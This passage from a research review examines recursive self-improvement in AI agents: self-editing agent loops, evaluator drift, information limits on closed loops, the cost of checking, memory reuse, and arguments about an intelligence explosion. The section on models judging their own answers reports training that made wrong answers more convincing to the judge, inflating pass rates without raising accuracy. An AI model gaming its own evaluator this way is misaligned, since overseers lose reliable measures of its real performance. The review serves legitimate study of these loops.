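Access to a benchmark did not always help either. When the agent could request SimpleQA scores during its work, it finished at 65.6%, far below its starting point. A loop with access to scores can still install a worse version if it isn't required to act on them.

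The researchers also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the same starting system. Neither did consistently better. With the general aim, Sol lowered the AIME score from 53.3% to 36.7%. Although the allowances were equal, Sol stopped after little more than an hour in each run without benchmark feedback, and Astra after four to seven hours, while the original system used 25 to 29. The comparison therefore measures how long each system kept working as well as its skill.

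*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removes all benchmark tasks from the loop. Its agent rewrites its own harness using records of earlier rewrites, which include its reasoning, tool calls and errors. For example, if the agent has trouble reading a long record, it may build a tool for searching long files. Two lines of agents run in parallel for ten generations. One focuses on missing capabilities and the other on changing plans when something fails. Each can read the other's latest record.

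The researchers evaluated the last agent in each line, without using scores to pick a winner, so selection cannot have inflated the results. One search used GPT-5.6 Sol to write the edits and GPT-5.6 Luna to do the tasks. The other used DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash. The table gives the average score of the two final agents from each search:

| Benchmark | GPT, start | GPT, final | DeepSeek, start | DeepSeek, final |
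|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | 75.0% | 76.2% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | 53.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 43.8% | 50.0% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

The searches cost $6.52 and $4.03, which was less than two rival methods that tested their agents on benchmark tasks. All six averages rose, which would be unlikely if the edits had no effect, but each pair of models had only one search.

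The results show less clearly whether the records and the changing improver caused the gains. On SWE-bench Verified, agents that could not read the records averaged 74.2% with GPT and 83.8% with DeepSeek. When the original agent wrote every edit, the averages were 74.6% and 83.8%. Across the two final agents, the full method solved four more tasks out of 240 than this fixed improver with GPT, and seven more with DeepSeek. Yang and colleagues say further work should examine how consistent the gains are across independent searches.

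The GPT agents built a tool for reading records of past edits and refined it over several generations, but never used it on a benchmark task. A benchmark score would therefore not measure any value the tool had for later self-modification.

SelfSearch could work without benchmark scores partly because self-modification and coding benchmarks draw on similar skills, and because the agent could run its code to see whether it worked. People also shaped the search by writing the goal and the two directions, and by refining the goal after reading records of pilot runs.

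### When a model judges its own answers

Where no program can check the answers, a loop may have to rely on a model's judgment. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what happens when a model's approval of its own answers becomes its training signal. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made the approved answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

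After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, but the share of correct answers had stayed at about 0.20. The pass rate depends on three numbers:

pass rate = *A* × *T* + (1 − *A*) × *F*

Here *A* is the true accuracy, *T* is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. At the start, the judge accepted 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716 of all answers. Training hardly changed *A*, but in one run it raised *F* from 0.651 to 0.906. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the new wrong answers, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing.

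The gap between pass rate and accuracy (*A*) cannot exceed 1 − *A*, so the problem is worst when a model is often wrong. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. In a run where the model could reason, its accuracy started at 0.836 and the gap was only 0.086. A loop that moves on to harder tasks would therefore become more vulnerable as its accuracy fell.

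Adding other judges helped only a little. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that required unanimous approval still accepted 55% of wrong answers, so the models' errors overlapped heavily (a high λ in the formula for shared judge bias).

A better remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review. In a test on 128 questions, this cut *F* to 0.012, from a rate of 0.719 when the judge was merely told to recompute the answer. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answers can be matched exactly. When Zhou trained the model on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem independently, the false approvals disappeared but accuracy in mathematics stayed flat. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy by about 3 points.

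The Red Queen Gödel Machine checks its learned evaluator against examples that people have already marked. Iacob and colleagues divide the search into epochs. In each epoch, one evaluator scores the agents and cannot change, while the search develops challengers and tests them on a fixed set of examples, such as olympiad proofs with human grades or papers that reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if a cautious estimate of its score on those examples beats the current evaluator's. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never compares results from different evaluators.

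Rescoring old agents costs money, so each epoch is longer than the last. If the search replaces evaluators only when the number of evaluations has grown by a factor of ρ, a budget of *B* evaluations requires at most ρ*B*/(ρ − 1) rescorings in total. With *B* at 800 and ρ at 2, the maximum is 1,600. Rescoring every agent after each evaluation would take about 320,000.

On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the resulting agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluators. Tests determine whether a task is passed, so a lenient judge cannot explain the gain. The evidence that the scientific papers improved is weaker. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those by the rival search's writer. The reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the evolved writer's papers and another 86%, according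 to a July 2026 blog post by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues.

The marked examples keep the evaluator from drifting, but the post acknowledges that they also limit it to what they can already measure. Iacob and colleagues try to overcome this limit by adding a second objective. One reviewer had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones, so the next reviewer was rewarded for rejecting the AI-written papers that the previous one had accepted. They kept the human decisions in the test because otherwise a reviewer could score well by rejecting everything.

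### Where new information comes from

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives a general reason why a loop needs something like those marked examples. Let *P*ₜ be a model's weights in round *t*, *Q*ₜ the training data that the model generates, and *X* the capability it is trying to acquire. The mutual information *I*(*P*ₜ; *X*) measures how much the weights reveal about *X*. If the model generates the data and trains on it without any other signal about *X*, then

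*I*(*P*ₜ₊₁; *X*) ≤ *I*(*P*ₜ, *Q*ₜ; *X*) = *I*(*P*ₜ; *X*)

The first step is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about something else. The second step holds because the generated data contains nothing about *X* that was not already in the weights. The information about *X* can therefore stay the same or shrink from round to round, but cannot grow. If a round of training erases some of it, later rounds cannot recover it without information from outside the loop.

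Tan and colleagues make a similar argument about MetaRSI. They call a loop without outside information a "closed amplifier", which can make better use of what the model already knows, up to some ceiling. They treat human supervision as one of several sources of outside information, different from the others mainly in its cost.

Scores can keep rising without contradicting the theorem, because a model can hold information that it fails to use. The model in Zhou's experiment got about 20% of the questions right when it had to answer at once and 93% when it could reason first. Fan and colleagues also raised accuracy largely by getting a model to finish its answers. A loop could produce large gains of this kind without the model learning anything new.

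*When Updating Stops Being Learning* acknowledges that the theorem also stops applying once the loop can use an outside check. Running a program is such a check, since the result can contradict the model's prediction. The agent in SelfSearch never saw a benchmark, but every failed edit gave it evidence about its own tools.

A proof checker is a slightly different case because a proof's validity follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would therefore learn nothing from the checker. But real models have limited computing power and make mistakes, and a checker lets them discard invalid proofs and train on valid ones. The theorem therefore sets no practical limit on how much mathematics a model could learn this way.

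A loop gains very little information from checks when the model almost always fails. If a candidate has a 50% chance of passing, a pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information. If the chance is one in a thousand, the result carries about 0.011 bits on average, so the loop would need roughly 90 such tests to gain one bit. Somebody also has to choose what to check, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the theorem was worth proving.

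### Tests that people had to repair

An outside check can also be wrong, as the reach test was in the robotics loop that ran for 123 rounds without success. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes this loop, which was meant to make a simulated robot put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. Coding agents could rewrite the robot's programs and skills and install other AI models. People could repair only the surrounding system, such as the evaluators, tests, memory and description of the robot's hardware. They made 113 repairs during the run, about two for every change to the robot's skills that the loop accepted.

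Some of the repairs made a difference. The condiments started outside the robot's view, but the evaluator did not report this, and the agent kept trying to improve how it chose among the objects it could see. After people fixed the evaluator, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in the planner it received, and built a working search skill.

Other problems lasted much longer. The robot's vision software could find shelves but could not tell which was the top one. The agent kept adding geometric rules to compensate, until the skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code. A small vision-language model picked out the right shelf in all four of the recorded views that Wang tried, but the loop began using such models only after a person suggested them. The loop's memory made the problem worse by recording some requests for new models as failed attempts,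 although no agent had acted on them.

Real improvements also failed to add up because the task had about fifteen steps in a row. Wang shows that if a change raises the success rate of one step by Δ, the success rate of the whole task rises by

(chance of reaching the step) × Δ × (chance of completing all later steps)

If each of the fifteen steps succeeded 80% of the time, the whole task would succeed 3.5% of the time. Raising the tenth step's success rate to 90% would add only 0.44 percentage points to that. The robot would also reach the tenth step in just 13% of attempts, so the loop would have few failures there to learn from. Almost all of the accepted changes concerned perception, the first step.

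Wang describes a single long experiment, which does not show how often such loops fail. The experiment does suggest that agents could take over some of the repairs. When an agent declined to change a skill and explained why, it had often found a fault in the testing machinery, which it was not allowed to fix.

*JustRUA* (2026) describes a smaller robotics loop that ran for five rounds with no manual edits. A coding agent reviewed recordings of the robot and revised a shared library of operations. The score on practiced tasks rose from 35.4 to 36.4, but the score on the evaluation tasks did not improve.

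### The cost of checking

Even a correct test uses computing every time the loop runs it. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how much in *The RSI Tax*. They gave agents a sequence of tasks and scored each attempt before letting the agent learn from it. They used four settings, pairing each of two models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna) with each of two sets of tasks (one in code repositories and one at the command line). They call all the tokens spent on improving the agent instead of doing the tasks the "RSI tax".

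One study compared five methods for improving an agent with an agent that never changed. Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the harness, EvoSkill searches for reusable skills, and ReasoningBank stores lessons in memory. The fifth method keeps a single note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model looks at any recent failures and revises the note, without testing whether the revision helps.

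| Method | Mean accuracy | Total tokens, in billions | Share of the RSI tax spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 54.5% | 0.93 | |
| ReasoningBank | 53.6% | 1.00 | None |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2.73 | 93.6% |
| One revised note | 59.2% | 0.95 | None |

The note matched or beat the three token-heavy methods in every setting and used about a third as many tokens. It still depended on an outside signal, because official test results showed the model which tasks it had failed. ReasoningBank used the model's own judgment to identify failures and did slightly worse than making no changes, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

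Some of the accuracy differences are small. With DeepSeek on command-line tasks, the note led Meta-Harness by one solved task out of 89. The expensive methods also had to test each change on two to four recent tasks, too few to distinguish most real improvements from luck. Larger tests might improve their results but would cost even more.

Short task sequences also favor methods that use few tokens on improvement, because there are few tasks in which to save those tokens back. In the same DeepSeek setting, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvement. Its agents then used 184 million tokens to do the tasks, compared with 214 million for the agents with the note, or about 0.34 million fewer per task. At that rate, and with no further updates, Meta-Harness would need about 1,700 tasks to save as many tokens as it had used on improvement.

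## Experiments on whether loops need stored results

The note that did well in *The RSI Tax* held at most 2,048 tokens, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine stores every working version it has ever made. Zhang and colleagues modeled their system partly on science, which they describe as cumulative because each innovation builds on earlier ones. Applied to a self-improvement loop, "cumulative" can mean three different things:

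- **Keeping gains:** the loop does not lose an improvement once it has found one.
- **Keeping records:** the improver can read what earlier rounds tried and how it turned out.
- **Keeping alternatives:** the loop can go back to versions other than the current best and develop them further.

A loop can keep a record of earlier versions without being able to build on all of them, but "archive" is used for both arrangements. SICA's improver reads about all earlier versions but always edits the best one, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit any version in its archive.

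### Continuing from the latest version

Zhang and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive. Each round edited the latest version that could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. This run did worse on both benchmarks than the full system, which reached 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 38.0% on the Polyglot development tasks. Zhang and colleagues explain that a poor edit makes later improvements harder because the damaged agent has to write the next edit.

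Removing the archive left the loop unable to develop alternatives or undo a bad edit. The paper presents the result as evidence for open-ended exploration, meaning a search that develops many different versions, but the loss of either ability could explain it.

Undoing an edit requires storing only one older version. Suppose every edit is equally likely to raise or lower an agent's score by 3 points. After ten rounds, a loop that always continues from its latest version will, on average, be at its starting score. A loop that undoes each edit that lowers the score will average 15 points higher, although it never stores more than two versions. The run without an archive therefore shows that a loop should keep its gains, but it provides little evidence about whether a loop needs a large archive.

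STOP's failure with GPT-3.5 supports the same conclusion, because STOP could not undo a bad edit either.

### Returning to weaker versions

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of alternatives more fairly in a run that always edited the highest-scoring agent. That loop kept its gains but abandoned every other line of development. It finished 10.3 points behind the full system on SWE-bench Verified and 8.0 points behind on Polyglot. The Polyglot gap is less likely to be luck, because repeat runs of the full system varied little on that benchmark, while SWE-bench Verified had no repeat runs.

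The family tree from the SWE-bench run suggests how the alternatives helped. In the line that led to the best agent, new agents scored lower than their parents at iterations 4 and 56, but later edits produced an agent that beat all of its predecessors. Sakana AI says that some of these weaker ancestors introduced features that led to large gains in their descendants. Agent 24 became the ancestor of a large group of improved agents. The archive also let the loop try the same idea more than once. Several agents built tools for making smaller edits to files, and their scores differed widely depending on how they had built them.

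A loop that always continued from its latest version would also have passed through the two dips, but it could not have abandoned the many edits that led to no improvement. Unlike either simpler rule, the full system allowed both.

Some of the lower-scoring ancestors may not have been worse agents. A score from 60 tasks can easily be several points too low, so part of the archive's value may be that it keeps agents that scored low by chance, which can then be developed further. More testing would also reduce the risk of discarding good agents, without developing ones that really are worse.

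In the search for training algorithms by Xia, Zhang and colleagues, the best algorithm also had a weak ancestor. But a single family tree cannot show whether a loop that always edited its best version would have found an equally good algorithm by a different route.

AIDE² shows that a loop can make progress without returning to weaker versions. Its outer loop always edits the best research agent so far, and the final agent beat the starting agent on all four outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues did keep records, however. The agent that writes the rewrites can read all the earlier proposals and their grades, so it can reuse a good idea from a rejected rewrite.

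AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine differ in too many ways for their results to settle the question:

- In AIDE², a separate agent that never changes writes all the rewrites. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the chosen version edits itself, so a poor choice of parent also means a poor improver.
- AIDE² runs each task several times and averages the scores, which makes it less likely to get stuck on a version that was merely lucky.
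- The tasks are different, and some kinds of system may be easier to improve one step at a time.
- The number of accepted rewrites varied widely between the three full runs of AIDE², so a rule could look good or bad in a single run.

A direct test would run AIDE² several times with its present rule and several times with the option of returning to earlier agents.

One change that AIDE² made to its research agent was to divide effort among five styles of solution, which favors alternatives. The outer loop therefore selected an agent that keeps alternatives, although the loop kept none itself. AIDE² also changed the agent in other ways, so the benefit of the five styles alone is unknown.

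Stored versions can also supply parts for new ones. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent tries several modifications, reads the resulting code and merges the compatible ones into its next version. The agent does not test the modifications on tasks, so an attempt can be useful even if it would have scored poorly.

### Whether later rounds build on earlier ones

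Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, studied a loop that keeps almost nothing except its gains. The loop revises a skill, which is a set of written instructions for an agent. In each round, the agent attempts about 40 tasks, and the same model then reads the results and proposes up to four edits. The next round uses the new skill unless its score on a validation set has fallen. The loop also saves the best skill so far and returns it at the end, but the model proposing edits never goes back to that skill or sees the rejected edits.

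The researchers tested three models on five benchmarks. They left out one combination that didn't work and ran each of the other 14 three times, with up to ten rounds per run. Only 55 of the 388 proposed skills set a new best score. In 11 of the 14 combinations, a revised skill did best on the validation set, and nine of these 11 skills also beat the original on held-out tests.

The share of proposals that set a new best fell from 23% in the first four rounds to 8% in later rounds. But six of the 11 chosen skills first appeared in rounds 6 to 9, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, stopping after four rounds would have missed most of them.

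Luck would produce both patterns, so neither shows that the later skills built on the earlier ones. If every proposal had been useless, there would still be about 80 new bests under the idealized assumptions of Chen and colleagues, or fewer if scores often tied. About 64% of those would come in the first four of ten rounds, close to the actual 69%. If the best proposal in a run were equally likely to come in any round, six or seven of the 11 chosen skills would come after round 4. One late "discovery" raised a validation score from 81.0% to 82.0%, or two more correct answers out of 200.

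The size of some gains is much better evidence that the loop found real improvements. On held-out spreadsheet tasks, the chosen skills raised scores by 28.8 to 37.7 points, depending on the model. The skills contained instructions to inspect the workbook, run a complete script, save the result and check the cells the agent was supposed to fill in.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Liu and colleagues also compared one attempt using the new skill with several independent attempts using the original. They counted a task as solved if any of the original skill's attempts succeeded, which favors the original. On questions answered from web search results, the repeated attempts reached 77.5%, close to the new skill's 77.9%. On spreadsheets, they reached only 54.8%, compared with 85.8% for the new skill. Keeping a gain therefore helped far more where the agent had learned a procedure it would rarely find by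 chance.

To test whether improvements build on earlier ones, a researcher could run the same loop but have every round edit the original skill. If the usual loop did better with the same number of proposals, the difference would measure the value of starting from earlier improvements.

The study also varied which attempts the improver saw. For each combination, one run showed it both successes and failures, another only failures, and a third only successes. All 11 chosen skills came from runs that showed it failures. With successes alone, the improver sometimes mistook a coincidence for a rule. In one case, based on eight correct answers to mathematics questions, it told the agent to write out its chosen option in full instead of giving the option's label. The validation score fell from 40.0% to 11.4%.

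### Reproducing a chain of human improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, participants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3 in a series of records, and each record-holder published the code. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns this history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the code of one record and tries to match the next.

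The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

(time of the current record − agent's time) / (time of the current record − time of the next record)

If the current record is 10 minutes, the next is 8 and the agent reaches 9.5, it has recovered 0.5 minutes of the 2-minute improvement, or 25%.

The agents could also receive hints about the next record's changes, in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in plain text, or a short paper. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The table shows the results with hints, as ranges over five methods of search:

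| Model | Pseudocode | Short paper | All three hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 40–43% | 12–25% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7–20% | 9–20% | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13–23% | 15–24% | 14–26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5–18% | 6–34% | 10–31% |

Even with a description of the answer, these models recovered less than half of the speedup. More information could also lower their results. One record depended on a software feature that may have been newer than the models' training data, so Zhao and colleagues added the feature's documentation to the hints. The share of the speedup recovered fell from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1.

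One search method started every attempt from the original code, while the others improved on the agent's own best attempts. With pseudocode, o3-mini did about equally well either way. With all three hints, it recovered 24% when it started from the original code each time and 35% to 46% when it built on its own work.

In all these tasks, the agent starts from code that people have already improved. Zhao and colleagues also ran a harder test in which o3-mini had to continue from its own previous solution, with all three hints at each step. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second speedup when it started that step from the human code.

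This looks like a failure to accumulate, but the scoring may exaggerate it. The formula measures each step from the previous human record, so an agent that has fallen behind must make up the lost time before it earns any credit. Suppose the successive human records are 40, 30 and 25 minutes. An agent that gets from 40 to 34 minutes has recovered 60% of the first speedup. If it then gets from 34 to 29, it scores only 20%, even though it saved 5 minutes, as much as people did at that step.

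The hints may also have become less useful as the agent's code diverged from the human code they described. A clearer test would report the minutes saved at each step and use hints written for the agent's own code.

These results are also old for the field. Newer models do much better at similar work in the Vals RSI Index, but each model in that benchmark starts from one fixed program, so it does not test whether a model can keep building on its own improvements.

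### Reading records of earlier work

An agent can store a lesson and never use it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore distinguishes retaining an update from showing that it improves later decisions, which requires a matched comparison on new tasks.

Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, made such comparisons for personal assistants that work for the same user over many sessions. Each test is a series of related tasks, and the agent starts each task in a new session, keeping only what it has stored. For example, an early task might reveal a user's preference that a later task requires the agent to apply without a reminder. The researchers ran each later task with and without access to stored material, keeping the model, prompt, tools and grading the same.

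They tested seven models with an agent framework called Hermes. Scores run from 0 to 1, and stored material raised the overall score of every model, by between 0.13 and 0.24. The gains depended heavily on what the agent had to reuse:

| What the agent reuses | Average gain | Range over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| A fact or preference | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| A correction to something stored earlier | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.36 |
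| A procedure with several steps | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Reference material that the researchers had supplied | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.11 |

The large gains for facts and corrections are expected, because an agent without access to its records cannot know what the user said. They show that the agents can look things up, but they are not evidence that experience has made the agents more skilled. The gains were much smaller for reusing a procedure, which is closer to what a self-improvement loop has to do.

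Whether records helped at all could depend on the framework. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes gained 0.13, whereas Agent-Zero lost 0.08, with a larger loss of 0.27 on remembered facts. Three of the five frameworks that Xue and colleagues tested did worse on procedures when they had access to stored material.

The Hermes logs show several ways the agent failed to save or reuse useful experience. It often planned before looking at its records. After completing a procedure, it sometimes left the steps in the session transcript or scattered them over several similar notes, so it had no single set of instructions to follow in later sessions. It could also accept a correction in one session and then read the outdated note in the next.

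Xue and colleagues built a new version, Hermes+, with a fix for each of these problems. The average gain from stored material rose from 0.13 to 0.15, which they say is a smaller difference than the variation between runs. Both versions scored 0.66 with stored material, so the gain grew only because Hermes+ did slightly worse without stored material.

The same problem affects one of the remedies tested alone, a rule that forces the agent to check its records before it answers. The rule raised the gain to 0.17 but lowered the score with records from 0.66 to 0.55, so anyone who compared only the gains would have chosen a worse agent.

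Stored experience has done less for agents facing more varied work. In *RecurSciBench*, experience with a range of scientific problems made little difference to how agents did on new ones. In *The RSI Tax*, the single revised note helped, but a memory full of lessons did not. The content of a record and the amount of it the agent had to read seem to have mattered more than whether a record existed.

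Few experiments remove the records from a loop in which an agent edits itself. In one that did, SelfSearch, the final agents scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Verified without the records, a difference that could be due to chance. In other loops, agents have added records without being told to. Hyperagents added their memory file, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a history of earlier attempts and why they had failed. The versions with these additions did well, but they also contained many other edits.

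SwarmRSI, which evolves a swarm of scientific agents, compares agents that inherit a research record with agents that start with an empty one. Chen and colleagues did not accept the comparison as evidence of a better improver, because the inherited record contains parts of earlier solutions. An agent that starts with part of the answer should finish ahead of one that starts with none of it, even if the two are equally good at research.

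If the goal is only to solve the problem, inheriting half of the answer is a real benefit of keeping records. To test whether the record also makes the agents better researchers, an experimenter could remove the solution code and leave only the lessons, or give the whole record to agents working on a different problem.

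## Arguments on whether self-improvement must proceed like science

People mean different things when they say that self-improvement must proceed like science. Some mean that a system has to test its changes because it can't prove in advance that they will work. Others mean that progress comes from many small contributions, or that each advance makes the next one harder to find. The first claim is hardly disputed, since almost every self-improvement loop built so far relies on testing. The debate is about the other two, and it began long before anyone had built such a loop.

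### Science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, treats science as the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he pointed out that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold in 50 years and that every discovery gives later researchers better tools. Yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before, because the additional people and better tools had only made up for the growing difficulty of the work.

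Chollet illustrated this with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each spends 100 points of effort on whichever remaining discoveries offer the most impact. Over 100 trials, the first researcher's discoveries had a total impact of 801 points on average, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concluded that discovery gets exponentially harder and that an AI doing research on AI would stagnate unless its computing power grew exponentially.

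The simulation supports a milder conclusion. In an exponential decline, each figure would be the same fraction of the one before, but here the second is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second. The figures are much closer to a rule in which total impact grows with the square root of total effort, which would give 801, 332 and 255. Suppose an AI's knowledge *K* equals √*E*, where *E* is the effort spent so far, and the AI adds effort at a rate equal to *K*. Its knowledge then grows at a rate of *K*/(2√*E*), which is always 1/2. Such an AI would make steady progress, without stagnating or exploding, until the easy discoveries ran out.

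In the 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that civilization, not any single brain, designs AI, and that civilization has long been improving its own tools. If one part of such a system improves quickly, he argued, other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017.

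Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had progressed linearly, but blamed human bureaucracies, which a single AI would not have. He also cited the world economy, which has kept growing exponentially because people found ways around its bottlenecks. This growth disproves the claim that no complex system can grow exponentially. But the economy also gained workers and machines, so we can't tell from its history how fast a self-improvement loop would improve on fixed hardware.

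Chollet also measured the impact of discoveries, while Yudkowsky measured economic output, so one could see linear progress and the other exponential growth in the same history. For example, if a program's efficiency doubles every year, its efficiency grows exponentially, but the number of doublings grows linearly.

### Many contributors or one program

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson argued that most innovation comes from many people making small improvements, with grand insights playing only a minor role, so a single self-improving project would have to outdo everyone else combined while the others traded with and copied one another. But he also thought that an economy run by machine minds might double in weeks or months.

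Yudkowsky's 2017 reply gives two examples of a single mind or program beating a crowd. In one, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently. The same may be true of AI, and a thousand copies of an AI researcher might achieve much less than a thousand times as much as one. Copies could exchange information faster than people can, but they might also all have the same idea.

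The other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed human knowledge of the game within three days. The best reply is that Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so each trial takes little compute and its result is certain. A loop that had to train a large model to test each idea would learn much more slowly.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argued that an AI could surpass people across a wide range of tasks only by continuing to make discoveries. They call a system open-ended if its products keep being new to an observer, who can still learn from past products to understand later ones better. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, is one of their examples, though only within Go. Programs of this kind are therefore used to argue both that discovery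 is essential and that one program can outpace human research.

Neither the argument for open-endedness nor the appeal to the scientific method in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* implies a limit on how fast self-improvement can proceed. Zhang and colleagues borrowed two practices from science, testing ideas and building on earlier ones, and a machine could in principle do both much faster than people.

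### The case for an explosion

Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design an even better machine, which could do the same.

This makes a second and a third improvement plausible, but doesn't show how large they would be. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, an endless series would add up to only twice the first. An intelligence explosion would require each machine's advantage as a designer to outweigh the greater difficulty of the next design.

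Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asks how much further improvement a system gets from the thinking it puts into improving itself. Part of its evidence is that human brains kept growing over the last few million years. Yudkowsky inferred that extra brain size must have become more beneficial as the brain's "software" improved. This is evidence that intelligence need not have diminishing returns, but the returns were surviving offspring, which may be a poor guide to the returns on AI research.

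The stronger argument is that AI can do things scientists can't. A human researcher needs decades of education, and the more there is to know, the longer it takes. Chollet saw this as one reason science was slowing. MIRI pointed out in its reply that software can copy what it knows, so it doesn't have to start from nothing as each new person does. An AI could also think faster. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might speed up progress 50-fold, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments.

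Copying spreads existing knowledge easily, but it cannot supply the results of experiments that have not been run. How much faster AI could improve itself therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for results.

### A growth model

Economists describe the contest between better researchers and harder problems with a simple equation. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. Let *L* be the amount of research effort. In suitable units,

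growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The growth rate is a percentage increase over time, such as 10% a month. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort speeds up progress. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

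Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*, and

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Here are two invented cases, both with β at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes six months:

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.35 |
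|---|---|---|
| Change in the growth rate when *A* doubles | Up 7% | Down 10% |
| Growth rate after ten doublings, compared with the start | 2.0 times | 0.35 times |
| Time taken by ten doublings | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |

At a constant growth rate, ten doublings would take five years. The first case is an intelligence explosion by the usual definition, but software would have to become about 1,000 times better before its growth rate doubled. λ would have to exceed β by much more for the explosion to be sudden.

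Progress could also jump when AI takes over the research, whichever exponent is larger. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If research effort rose 1,000-fold, progress would become 63 times faster with λ at 0.6 and 11 times faster with λ at 0.35. In the second case, progress would then slow, but after ten doublings it would still be about four times as fast as before the takeover. Progress could therefore be very fast for years even if returns diminish as they do in science.

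### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from a period in which *A* grew at a steady rate. During such a period, *L*^λ must have risen exactly as fast as *A*^β, which means that

λ/β = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *L*

If software doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, the ratio is 2.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) showed that many fields need more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. This finding alone can't determine whether AI software is above or below the threshold, though it may seem to support Chollet. Ideas became harder to find both in chipmaking and in the US economy as a whole, but the ratio of progress doublings to effort doublings was very different. Keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the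 early 1970s. That rise happened over about four decades, so effort doubled roughly every ten years while the number of transistors doubled every two, which gives a ratio of about 5. For the US economy, the paper's estimates imply a ratio of only about a third.

Forethought collected estimates of how quickly the efficiency of AI software doubles. In image recognition, the computing power needed to train a system to a given level halved about every 16 months. For language models, it halved about every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model at a given level fell faster, halving every 3.6 months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on an efficiency doubling time of about six months for both training and running models.

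With that figure, the ratio is above 1 if research effort takes longer than six months to double. Forethought measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown.

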